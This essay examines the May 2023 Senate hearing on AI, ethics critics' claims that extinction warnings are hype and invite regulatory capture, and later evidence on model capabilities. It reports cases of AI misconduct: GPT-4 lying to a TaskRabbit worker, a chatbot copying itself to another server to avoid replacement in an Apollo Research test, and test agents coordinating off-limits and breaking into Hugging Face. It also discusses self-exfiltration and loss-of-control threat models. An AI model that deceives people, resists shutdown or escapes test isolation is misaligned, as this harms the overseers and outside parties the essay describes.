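# AI ethics critics and the existential-risk framing of the May 2023 Senate AI hearing

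## What was said at the hearing, and who objected

On May 16, 2023, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on how Congress should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Three witnesses testified: Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a longtime critic of the methods behind current AI. Altman asked the senators to require a government license for the most powerful AI systems, and they received him warmly.

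Some researchers who study the social harms of AI, such as Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West, criticized the hearing within days. Others, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, objected to a wider public conversation in which executives and scientists warned that AI might destroy humanity. Between them, the critics argued that talk of catastrophe is hype, meaning claims about a technology's power that go beyond the evidence and help those who sell it; that it helps companies capture the officials who are supposed to regulate them; and that it draws attention from harms already happening.

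Applied to the hearing, these charges assume that it was framed around existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. The full transcript, which the government printed as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), supports that assumption much less than some accounts of the hearing suggest. The remedy Altman proposed is an important exception.

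### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, six months before the hearing. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, compared such models to a much larger version of a phone's auto-complete, because they predict one likely word after another until they have produced an answer. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023.

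In March 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to stop developing more powerful models for six months. Fortune (2023) noted on the day of the hearing that Marcus had joined the call. About two weeks before the hearing, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, left Google so that he could warn publicly about machines taking control from people. Such warnings mostly concern systems more capable than ChatGPT, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Definitions of AGI vary, and the witnesses differed on how near it was. Marcus suggested 50 years, while Altman said that it might take a long time and that he was not sure.

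Two research communities were already working on the dangers of AI, largely apart from each other. AI safety researchers study severe accidents, severe misuse and loss of control of advanced systems. AI ethics researchers study present harms from systems already in use, including discrimination, false information, loss of privacy and exploited labor, and they ask who holds power over the technology. Will Oremus, who covers technology for The Washington Post, described the difference in *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark*, an interview on the public-radio show On the Media the week of the hearing. He said one camp worries that AI will get too smart, while the other worries that it is too dumb for the work people are about to give it.

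AI ethics and AI safety overlap. Oremus listed people's misuse of AI as an ethics concern, but safety researchers study the severe cases. Marcus told the senators that the term "AI safety" was complicated in his field because it has a short-term and a long-term meaning, and he wanted both kinds of work funded.

### What the senators asked about

Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, the chair, opened by playing a recording in which software that cloned his voice read remarks ChatGPT had written. He then listed harms that he said people had already seen, including disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women and impersonation fraud, and called the loss of jobs perhaps his biggest nightmare. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican, wondered whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb.

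The witnesses' opening statements were also mostly about the present. Montgomery named bias, misinformation and misuse, and asked for rules on particular uses of AI instead of on the technology itself. Marcus described a chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment, and another that seemed to have played a part in a suicide. Altman spoke of "serious risks" without saying what they were. His written testimony has headings for privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic impacts. Its closest references to catastrophe are brief mentions of an outside test of whether GPT-4 could act autonomously and of future capabilities that might destabilize public safety and national security.

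Thirteen senators then spoke in turn for about seven minutes each, and a few had a second turn. The session lasted just under three hours.

| Senator | Main subjects of the questions |
|---|---|
| Blumenthal (D) | Test scorecards and "nutrition labels" for models; jobs; privacy; which uses need the strictest rules; how soon self-aware AI might arrive |
| Hawley (R) | Elections and the prediction of public opinion; targeting with personal data; a six-month pause; a right to sue |
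| Durbin (D) | Liability; which agency could act; international rules |
| Blackburn (R) | Copyright and payment for musicians; privacy |
| Klobuchar (D) | False information about polling places; payment for local news; researchers' access to data |
| Graham (R) | Liability; a licensing agency; China; drones that select their own targets |
| Coons (D) | Giving models explicit values; elections and the European approach; international bodies |
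| Kennedy (R) | Which two or three rules to adopt, assuming that someone might use AI to kill everyone; who would administer them |
| Hirono (D) | What counts as a harmful request; faked images; how licensing could work, including for AGI |
| Padilla (D) | Languages other than English; bias; kinds of AI other than chatbots |
| Ossoff (D) | The scope of a law; police use of predictions; privacy; children |
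| Booker (D) | A new agency; OpenAI's business model; concentration of power in a few companies |
| Welch (D) | The dangers that a new agency would have to avoid |

Only Blumenthal, Kennedy and Hirono asked questions that touched on extinction, AGI or self-aware machines. The closest the senators came to a shared frame was regret about social media. At least six of them (Blumenthal, Durbin, Graham, Coons, Padilla and Booker) described how Congress or the companies had handled it as a mistake or a failure. Much of the regret concerned Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. KTVZ, a local television station, reported that a belief on Capitol Hill that Congress had erred in granting that protection added to Altman's appeal.

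Lindsey Graham of South Carolina asked whether OpenAI claimed the liability protection that social media companies have under Section 230. Altman said that it did not, that Section 230 was not the right framework, and that companies should bear clear responsibility, but he left the details to a future law. In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, Marcus recalled senators who felt guilty about social media and wanted to do better with AI.

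### The passages on catastrophe

The risk of catastrophe came up early in the hearing, when Blumenthal quoted Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. The sentence is hard to read that way, but Altman did not correct him. He talked about jobs, predicted that better ones would come, and urged the senators to think of GPT-4 as a tool and not a creature.

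After giving his own view on employment, Marcus said he did not think unemployment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told the senators what was. Altman replied that he feared the industry could "cause significant harm to the world," and said this could happen in many different ways, without naming any.

John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only senator to say outright that AI might kill everybody. He asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might do so, on purpose or by accident, and to name two or three rules they would adopt. Montgomery returned to transparency and high-risk uses. Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs. He also wanted an agency that could recall products, and more funding for safety research. Altman took the hypothesis most literally. Besides a licensing agency and independent audits, he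 proposed tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild," meaning copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. He spent one sentence on this test for loss of control, a central worry of AI safety.

Jon Ossoff of Georgia pressed Altman to say which capabilities should bring a model under the strictest rules. Altman named the ability to manipulate people's beliefs and behavior, and the ability to help create new biological agents. Marcus told Cory Booker of New Jersey that self-improving machines were a genie still in the bottle. Blumenthal later asked how soon self-aware, self-learning AI might be usable. Marcus said that he had no idea about self-awareness, but that much greater self-improvement could come in 2 years or in 20. Blumenthal then turned to which present uses of AI need the strictest rules.

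### Three meanings of "framing"

Whether the hearing had an existential-risk framing depends on whether one looks at what the participants spent their time discussing, which fear the public took away, or what problem the proposed remedy was meant to address.

The hearing spent most of its time on current risks rather than existential ones. Near the end, Marcus said that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk," and added that he did not think things had reached that point yet. A few minutes later, Altman said they had spent "most of the time today on current risks." He called this appropriate and welcomed it, but asked that people also make time for the challenges of more capable systems. Hawley closed with a list of the dangers he had heard the technology posed "even in its current form," which included lost jobs, invaded privacy, manipulated behavior and opinions, and degraded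 elections, but not extinction.

The hearing disappointed people who wanted to hear about extinction. Diziet (2023) summarized it in *Brief notes on the Senate hearing on AI oversight*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety is a main subject. Diziet listed job loss, bias, targeted advertising, election interference and copyright as the main topics, and found very little about the existential risks of AGI. Diziet also noted that Altman said nothing explicit about these risks even when Marcus prompted him, and hoped for more questions like Kennedy's.

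Oremus, by contrast, told On the Media that the worry about AI going rogue was the prevalent way of thinking at the hearing, which "really focused more on the speculative harms." This description of the three-hour hearing is wrong. Some of the questions he gave as examples of neglect did come up: Blumenthal asked all three witnesses about jobs, and Marcus warned about chatbots that give medical advice and repeatedly asked for disclosure of training data. Oremus himself went on to mention the exchanges on copyright, transparency and liability.

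The Verge made a narrower and better-supported complaint. It reported that industry representatives had focused on hypothetical future harms and paid little attention to known ones, and that facial recognition, which has led to wrongful arrests of Black people, came up only once, in passing. It was right about facial recognition, since Blumenthal mentioned a government accuracy test for it and moved on. The Verge also contrasted the hearing with a draft European ban on predictive policing, but Ossoff had asked what should happen when police seek a warrant based on a model's prediction about a person. Altman answered that nobody should be prosecuted on the basis of an AI system's output.

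A fairer version of the objection is that the senators talked mostly about near-term harms, but often not the ones that AI ethics researchers had spent years documenting. They discussed elections, copyright and liability at length. Alex Padilla of California was the only senator to make unequal treatment of different groups his main subject, and nobody asked about the workers who label data for these systems. Marcus mentioned the climate impact of training large models during an answer about international rules. Researchers of those subjects could reasonably feel that the hearing had neglected them, but talk of extinction was not the reason, since songs and polling places took up far more of the time.

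The fear that made headlines is a different matter. ABC News put Altman's most ominous line in its headline, and Zahn (2023), in *OpenAI CEO warns Senate*, opened with the warning of "significant harm to the world." Brooke Gladstone, who hosts On the Media, treated a warning of great harm to society as the headline of the day, and her program played the same answer after clips about the pause letter and Hinton. After those clips, a vague sentence sounds like a prediction of doom. Other coverage was different. The Spokesman-Review set the hearing against lost jobs, scams and falsehoods, and Fortune quoted Hawley on elections, jobs and security. Still, someone who knew the hearing only from its most repeated quotation could easily believe that it had been about the end of the world.

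The critics' case is strongest against the proposed remedy, licensing. Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii doubted that any licensing scheme could cover so vast a tool. Altman first suggested labeling AI-generated images, and she replied that labels do not require a license. He agreed, and said licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for progress toward AGI, which he wanted governments to treat as seriously as other very powerful technologies. Hirono said she agreed with him.

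The hearing is remembered for a licensing proposal that Altman, its best-known advocate, described as a rule for systems that did not yet exist. GPT-4, which OpenAI was then selling, would not have needed a license. The Verge called this a rhetorical feint. But when Graham asked whether "these tools you're creating" should need a license, Altman said yes, without distinguishing between present and future models. He also endorsed several measures for systems already on the market, including independent audits, labels and a right for users to keep their data out of training. Montgomery proposed rules that would have applied immediately to AI in credit and hiring, and Marcus wanted a review of anything a company meant to release to 100 million people. Of all these ideas, licensing was the most clearly shaped by fears about future AI.

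### Who objected to what

The most direct criticism of the hearing came from researchers whom CNBC (2023) interviewed in the days after it. Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, which researches AI and power, said that lawmakers' praise for Altman at times sounded almost like "celebrity worship." Myers West, AI Now's managing director, saw little interest in accountability. Safiya Umoja Noble of the University of California, Los Angeles, who wrote a book on how search engines reinforce racism, found it disheartening that Congress let chief executives set the terms. Meredith Broussard of New York University, who writes about race, gender and disability bias in technology, distrusted companies that ask for regulation. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that lawmakers had begun with corporate interests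 when they could have asked the companies last, though she credited Altman for his comments on Section 230. Mitchell testified before the same subcommittee in September 2024 (Hendrix, 2024).

These remarks to CNBC concern the senators' friendliness, the people they associated with and the rules that might follow, not extinction. Of the five, Myers West was the one who tied the hearing to talk of future AI. She told The Verge that industry figures "position accountability right out into the future," usually by bringing up AGI. Her complaint fits the Hirono exchange closely but the rest of the session rather poorly.

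Gebru and Bender, probably the best-known critics of existential-risk talk, had a broader target than the Senate hearing. Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, when the company pushed her out in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. Six days after the hearing, Pringle (2023), in *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a ‘gold rush’*, reported her view that talk of AI thinking for itself assigns agency to a tool and so lets its builders escape responsibility. Gebru called such talk "extremely distracting." She was talking about the industry in general, so her words are not evidence of what she thought of the hearing.

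Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, testified to a House committee that October about what she called "technologies being marketed as 'artificial intelligence.'" In December, she and the sociologist Alex Hanna discussed the year's hearings on the podcast they host, in *Congressional 'AI' Hearings Say More about Lawmakers* (Bender and Hanna, 2023). Bender called the hearings "rich sources of hype," and she counted exaggerated warnings as hype along with exaggerated praise. Among other examples, they criticized a House member's speech that ChatGPT had written and the background paper for Bender's own hearing. Bender also said that some members and their staff were asking good questions.

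## The charge that talk of extinction is hype

Anyone who calls a warning of extinction hype has to show both that it goes beyond the evidence and that it is good for business. An accurate description of a dangerous product is not hype even if the company profits from it, and neither is an exaggerated fear that benefits no seller.

The critics' argument has four steps:

1. A warning that a product could end humanity implies that the product is immensely powerful.
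2. The evidence does not show such power.
3. Companies gain from the impression, because it attracts investors, customers and respectful officials.
4. Talk of what the machine might do draws responsibility away from the people who built it.

A company could blame a powerful machine as easily as a weak one, so the point about responsibility might hold even if the point about evidence were wrong.

### From parrots to the pause letter

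The argument grew out of the paper that led to Gebru's departure from Google. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models had become too big. They objected to the energy used in training and to training datasets too large to document. They also thought researchers were misreading the models' success on tests of language understanding.

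A language model predicts likely words, whereas people use words to refer to things and convey what they intend. Bender and her co-authors argued that text alone contains only the forms of words, so a model trained on it has no access to meaning. They called such a model a stochastic, or random, parrot because it works by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability. Readers supply the missing meaning, because people automatically assume that someone meant the fluent language they read. Models that did well on tests of understanding were often relying on accidental clues in the questions, which researchers could show by removing the clues.

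The dangers the paper describes come from readers making this mistake and do not require a powerful machine. In one of its examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. The software did not understand the words it translated, and nobody had meant the sentence that led to the arrest.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published the open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter's opening sentence attributed profound risks to AI with "human-competitive intelligence," and its first footnote cited *Stochastic Parrots* in support. Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written that paper to warn people against seeing intelligence in these systems, and they replied to the letter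 on March 31.

They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media. But they said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They wrote that language about powerful digital minds exaggerates what automated systems can do and deceives people into imagining a sentient being behind the text. They concluded that "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders" (quoted in Axbom, 2023). According to the summary on the website of Gebru's institute, DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they want regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

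Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that citing researchers implies only that they endorse the sentence that cites them. This is a weak defense, because that sentence mentioned human-competitive intelligence, which is what the four disputed.

The critics were less convincing about who stood to gain. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter promoted a narrative that benefited the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, and Elon Musk was putting together his own AI company. Tegmark said that Musk did not help draft the letter. Whatever Musk's motives were, demanding that companies stop building their next product is an unlikely way to promote it. OpenAI, which sold the model named in the letter, had an obvious reason to dislike the proposal,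 and Altman did not sign. He agreed with parts of it but thought it lacked "technical nuance," according to De Vynck's *The debate over whether AI will destroy us is dividing Silicon Valley*.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, another researcher cited in the letter, had co-written a paper arguing that AI already in use could add to existential risk by influencing decisions about matters such as climate change and nuclear war. She said AI did not need human-level intelligence to do this. Warnings of catastrophe therefore don't always make AI look impressive, and the first step of the critics' argument applies only to those that do. These include the most famous ones, in which machines outthink people and take control.

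### Who gains from the warning

On May 30, 2023, two weeks after the Senate hearing, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including Hinton, Altman and Microsoft's chief technology officer, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*. In Heaven's June 2023 article *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said the wording was deliberate because "existential risk" can mean many things and the center did not want people to think of a ruined economy.

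Bender and Hanna attacked the statement that summer in a Scientific American opinion article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They also cited Altman's Senate testimony that AI could go "quite wrong" as an allusion to extinction, although his answer about his worst fear did not mention extinction. They denied that language models could reason and compared them to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers to questions. Microsoft researchers had reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Bender and Hanna called such work junk science because OpenAI would not disclose its training data, so outsiders could not check whether the model had already seen the test problems.

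Whittaker made a similar case in interviews. In May 2023, in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, she said she saw no evidence that large models had "the spark of consciousness." She compared the fear of them to children telling ghost stories until everyone is terrified. The following month she told Heaven that there was "no more evidence now than there was in 1950" that AI would pose existential risks. In a Slate interview excerpted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she described AI as statistical systems that companies claim are intelligent and that a few corporations control.

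Her remark about consciousness does not address the main argument for existential risk, which concerns what a system can plan and do. In Hinton's version, which he gave to a journalist in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set itself intermediate goals will realize that it has to survive to finish the task people gave it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who is not the Mitchell of *Stochastic Parrots*, gave the magazine a more direct reply. She said that a person asked for a cup of coffee does not start by accumulating all the world's resources and making sure nobody can stop them. She thinks Hinton's argument rests on a mistaken assumption about how intelligence works. Her example shows that intelligent agents need not behave as he fears, but not that artificial ones won't.

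The same essay contains better evidence of hype than anything the critics offered in 2023. In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 could not solve a CAPTCHA, so it hired a person through TaskRabbit and lied that it was visually impaired. Transcripts show that the testers had told the model to hire someone and had given it an account, a false name and a credit card. They also prompted it when it lost track of the task. OpenAI's published account of GPT-4 left out these prompts and interventions. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told the story on television as an example of AI manipulating people. GPT-4 did produce the lie, but OpenAI's version made it look much more independent than it was.

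It is harder to say how much money such stories bring in. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) credits the illusion of a thinking machine with attracting investors, and reports that global investment in AI was $252.3 billion in 2024. She does not separate the effect of the illusion from that of products customers find useful, or isolate the effect of extinction warnings. It is a reasonable guess that such warnings help companies raise money.

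Proof that someone gave a warning out of self-interest would not show that the warning was false. A locksmith profits from the fear of burglars, but one has to look at burglary figures to know whether that fear is justified. A speaker's self-interest is a good reason to demand independent evidence.

Commercial interest does not reliably predict who issued the warnings. Yann LeCun, then chief scientist at Meta, called the talk of doom "preposterously ridiculous," and Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, called it "an absurd use of our time." Both worked for companies that had reason to make AI look powerful, so they should have welcomed talk of extinction if it were simply good advertising.

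Some scientists gave something up to issue the warning, or had little to gain from it. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computer science's highest award with Hinton and LeCun, signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. Fortune reported that Hinton gave up a senior job to speak out, although Brown writes in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that his age was also a reason.

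Hinton was not a complete outsider. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs* noted that he still said Google had "acted very responsibly." Whittaker portrayed him as a millionaire who had invested in many AI startups, and Margaret Mitchell told Fortune she was upset that he had not spoken out during his decade of influence at Google. These are fair complaints about his record, but neither explains why he would invent a danger.

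Sincere people with no intention of advertising AI can still repeat a frightening story without its context. In a lecture in July 2025, Hinton described a chatbot that learned that researchers were going to replace it and copied itself to another server. He presented this as a sign that it did not want to be shut down. Quanta Magazine traced the story to a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety group that had told the chatbot to achieve its goal "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a passage in a document from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

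The charge of hype should apply most easily to Altman, since he was selling the product. Yet he urged the senators to see GPT-4 as a tool and not a creature, the opposite of the mystification that Bender and Gebru complained about. Two weeks later he signed the extinction statement. These positions are consistent if the statement refers to future systems, as his licensing proposal did. Still, a company that sells today's tool benefits when people believe it is also close to building something that could end the world. The charge therefore fits the statement better than his testimony, and whether it is correct depends on how close such systems were.

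### What the systems turned out to be able to do

Bender and Hanna have not changed their minds about AI's capabilities. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, a May 2026 podcast episode, they criticized a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont had hosted on the existential threat of AI (Bender and Hanna, 2026). When David Krueger, an AI researcher on the panel, said he would be surprised if superintelligence took 20 years, Bender replied that she would be too, because "I think it's never gonna happen!"

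Hanna discussed scores on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real programming problems. The best model solved about 2% of them in late 2023, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 93.9% in 2026. Hanna said such tests do not measure performance in the real world, and Bender said the answers might have been in the training data. They had raised the same objection about GPT-4 three years earlier, and it is a sensible one to raise about a published benchmark.

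The objection that models repeat their training text or exploit accidental clues does not apply to recent results on unsolved problems, because no training text contained the answers and there were no such clues. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder (2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. By July a counterexample found with another model, Fable, had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the counterexample is very quick to check and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

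One can still deny that the models understand their proofs in the sense Bender and Gebru meant in 2021, because that was a claim about meaning. But in 2023 Bender and Hanna went further and concluded that the models could not reason and worked like a toy that gives random answers. They were badly wrong about what the systems could do. People who took the companies' claims seriously in 2023 were closer to the truth.

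But to be a danger to humanity, a system with mathematical talent would also have to act against people's wishes, acquire the means to do enormous harm and keep people from stopping it. The most relevant evidence of 2026 concerns the first condition. In July, OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The independent evaluator METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

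This was coordinated action outside the limits of a test, which is hard to reconcile with Bender's description, two months earlier, of agents as text generators connected to other software so that they take "random actions." It also fell far short of an attempt to survive or seize power, let alone kill everyone. It supports the worry that capable agents will pursue a narrow goal by means their developers did not want, which is part of the case for existential risk.

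The episode also makes it less important whether a machine truly wants anything. Melanie Mitchell, who doubts that AI systems have any drive to preserve themselves, told Quanta Magazine that if people let them loose with access to a bank account, "even if they're just role-playing, it could still have catastrophic effects." Hanna similarly said of Sanders's panel that what matters is which systems people connect these tools to and how much control they give up. On this point the skeptics nearly agree with the AI safety researchers they criticize.

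### Responsibility without weak machines

Much of what the critics say about responsibility would also be true of very capable systems. Bender's encyclopedia article describes how officials can use software to avoid answering for a decision. In September 2025 the prime minister of Albania announced that a chatbot called Diella would become a cabinet minister and make decisions about public contracts, to prevent corruption. Bender argues that such decisions almost certainly require judgment, and that the politicians elected to exercise it were shirking their duty. Her objection would still apply to a better chatbot, which might even make it more tempting for officials to avoid responsibility.

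Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher at Northeastern University and the guest on the May 2026 episode, applied the point to existential risk. She said that people who compare AI to nuclear weapons forget that nobody talks about a bomb as if it made its own decisions. Everyone understands that governments build bombs and decide whether to use them. In her view, the panelists attributed all agency to an imaginary future being and left out the people who build, deploy and profit from AI.

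This is unfair to some of them. Many of those who warn that AI might escape human control also blame the people building it. Sanders had opened by accusing the richest and most powerful people in the world of building "a runaway train with no brakes." Bender herself conceded that Krueger seemed to hold the companies partly accountable, though she saw this as part of what made his argument insidious. The pause letter also asked the labs to stop.

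The critics are right that a company can use a story about its machine to avoid blame. Stronger machines make this easier, because a sentence such as "the agents broke in" is now literally true, yet it leaves out who ran the test and who failed to isolate the agents. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

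## The charge that the hearing invited regulatory capture

A company that accepts responsibility for its machines can still try to influence how the law defines that responsibility. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, use the term regulatory capture for industry influence that leads to policies harmful to the public interest. Not all influence is capture, because officials need some information from the people who build AI to write sensible rules about it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons why AI regulation is especially prone to capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

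The objections to the hearing involve three forms of capture:

- Rules can cost so much to follow that they keep smaller rivals out of the market.
- Officials can depend so heavily on companies for expertise that they come to see the problem as the companies do.
- Companies can support regulation in general, and get credit for it, while they lobby against particular rules.

It is hard to make all three accusations about the same proposal, because a license can shut out rivals only if the government requires one. If Altman praised licensing because he expected nothing to come of it, he was not relying on it to protect OpenAI's market.

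### Who would need a license

In his opening statement, Altman suggested that the government combine licensing with testing for models above a certain level of capability. Graham pointed out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to license anyone who wants to build a nuclear power plant, and he proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licenses for AI companies. Altman agreed at every step, including that the agency should be able to put a company out of business.

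Ravit Dotan, who led AI ethics work at the University of Pittsburgh and at a startup, told CNBC that smaller companies feared rules so cumbersome that only big companies could deal with them. Axios' *AI leaders* (2023) reported that some people in the industry shared this fear and expected effective regulation to lock in the lead of Google and the alliance of OpenAI and Microsoft.

To see how this could happen, suppose a license costs every AI developer, large or small, $2 million a year in tests, audits and lawyers. In the example below, the large firm and the challenger both want to sell very powerful models, while the startup's model is much weaker.

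| Invented firm | Yearly revenue | Cost if every developer needs a license | Cost if only powerful models need one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm | $1 billion | $2 million (0.2% of revenue) | $2 million (0.2%) |
| Challenger | $50 million | $2 million (4%) | $2 million (4%) |
| Startup | $5 million | $2 million (40%) | Nothing |

A licensing rule without a threshold might put a startup out of business while barely affecting a large firm. A threshold protects the startup but not a challenger, which needs a license just as it becomes a serious competitor.

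Altman did propose a threshold when Ossoff asked him what a law should cover. He said the easiest line to draw would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, which regulators would have to adjust as methods became more efficient. He preferred a line based on what a model can do, which he thought would be more accurate but harder to define. Startups, researchers and open-source developers with less capable models would come under a different framework. He later told Peter Welch of Vermont that the regulatory pressure "should be on us," on Google and on the few other leading companies. He also warned that a new agency could impose a burden that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not.

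*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach 2026), which analyzes the six hearings the subcommittee held on AI in 2023 and 2024, treats Altman's concern for small companies as rhetoric. Leach argues that he was borrowing the appeal of small business and open science for an industry in which the most powerful firms buy startups or poach their staff. She may be right about his motives, but anyone can check whether a bill contains a threshold, and a threshold would have benefited small firms whether or not Altman cared about them.

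Licensing would be a more serious problem for the challenger, although the fee would probably matter least. Altman told Booker that few companies would be able to train the most advanced models because of the resources required. If the challenger has to spend $100 million on training, a $2 million license adds 2% to the bill. An agency that took a year to decide on its application, or refused it, would do far more damage.

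Booker asked whether there was danger in having so few companies at the leading edge. Altman answered that this also had benefits, since the government would have fewer companies to watch, but he added that there had to be enough to give consumers a choice. Regulators could easily find it attractive to have fewer companies to oversee.

Participants in the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing raised these dangers themselves. Marcus told Welch that regulatory capture was an obvious peril, in which the government appears to be acting but only keeps out "the little players." Blumenthal warned that rules can "enable the big guys to get bigger." Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to watch, and that this had been the country's history for 100 years.

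### Deference and expertise

CNN (2023) reported that Altman had dinner with more than 60 House members the evening before the hearing. On the day of the hearing, he also spoke at an event that House Speaker Kevin McCarthy attended. Blumenthal and Booker both mentioned at the hearing that they had spoken with him privately. Blumenthal said Altman cared "deeply and intensely," and Booker said he believed in Altman's values. Even Marcus, who had just told the senators not to trust the big companies, said Altman's sincerity was obvious to someone sitting next to him. Deccan Herald contrasted this with the hearings at which lawmakers had scolded Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos.

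Kennedy went furthest, asking Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had just proposed. Altman got a laugh by saying that he loved his current job. Myers West told CNBC that "Oh, you should be in charge of a new regulatory agency" was not a posture of accountability, though Kennedy had not quite said that. Kennedy then asked whether other people would be qualified, and Altman offered to send recommendations. That exchange deserved more attention, because a company that suggests names for the agency that will license it can influence the agency without having its own chief executive run it.

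According to the AI Now Institute, Myers West thought the friendly hearing showed how well private events such as the dinner had worked. She also complained that executives such as Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, were spreading the idea that AI is too difficult for Congress to understand. She called this "a convenient narrative" because it moves accountability from elected officials to the industry. Kennedy had begun his questions by asking the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI.

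Congress kept consulting executives. The Daily Beast counted 13 chief executives of technology companies among the 22 people expected at the AI forum that Senator Chuck Schumer organized later in 2023. The subcommittee's own hearings were more balanced than Leach suggests. She writes that participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, ten of sixteen by her count, but she also reports that 21 people testified. Only nine worked for technology companies at the time, including Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face. Leach's ten seems to include Marcus and Bengio, two academics who had signed the call for a pause. The May 2023 hearing fits her description better, since two of its three witnesses were company officers. Nobody testified on behalf of people harmed by AI, and Noble wanted such people included.

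Leach also argues that senators adopted the industry's belief that nobody can stop AI. Blumenthal and Booker did dismiss the idea of a pause. But Marcus, who said he had signed the letter to call attention to the problems, agreed with Booker that a pause was unrealistic, so one cannot simply trace the belief to the executives.

The senators were deferential, but some understood that the companies' expertise gave them an advantage over regulators. Blumenthal told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies' scientists would "run circles around them" unless the government had money and scientific expertise of its own. Marcus wanted independent scientists to examine models before release. Either remedy would make officials less dependent on the companies, whereas refusing to hear from Altman would have left the senators knowing even less.

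### Welcoming regulation and fighting rules

Richard Durbin of Illinois, the chair of the full committee, called it historic that large companies had come to plead for regulation. Broussard was less impressed, telling CNBC that Facebook had said for years that it was ready for regulation and then lobbied for "exactly the opposite." According to the AI Now Institute, Myers West found it ironic to hear about harm from people who were "rapidly releasing into commercial use" the systems responsible for it.

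At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal described industries that say they favor rules, "but not those rules," and turn out to dislike every rule. He then said he sensed a genuine willingness in the witnesses.

A company that wants no regulation at all could benefit from calling for a powerful new agency, because the debate over one can last for years, and companies have no new duties in the meantime. Mitchell objected that creating one would "completely slow down any progress," because the government already fails to give its existing agencies enough resources. Several researchers told CNBC that officials should concentrate on enforcing existing laws. They applauded a joint statement in which federal agencies asserted that they could already act against discrimination by AI.

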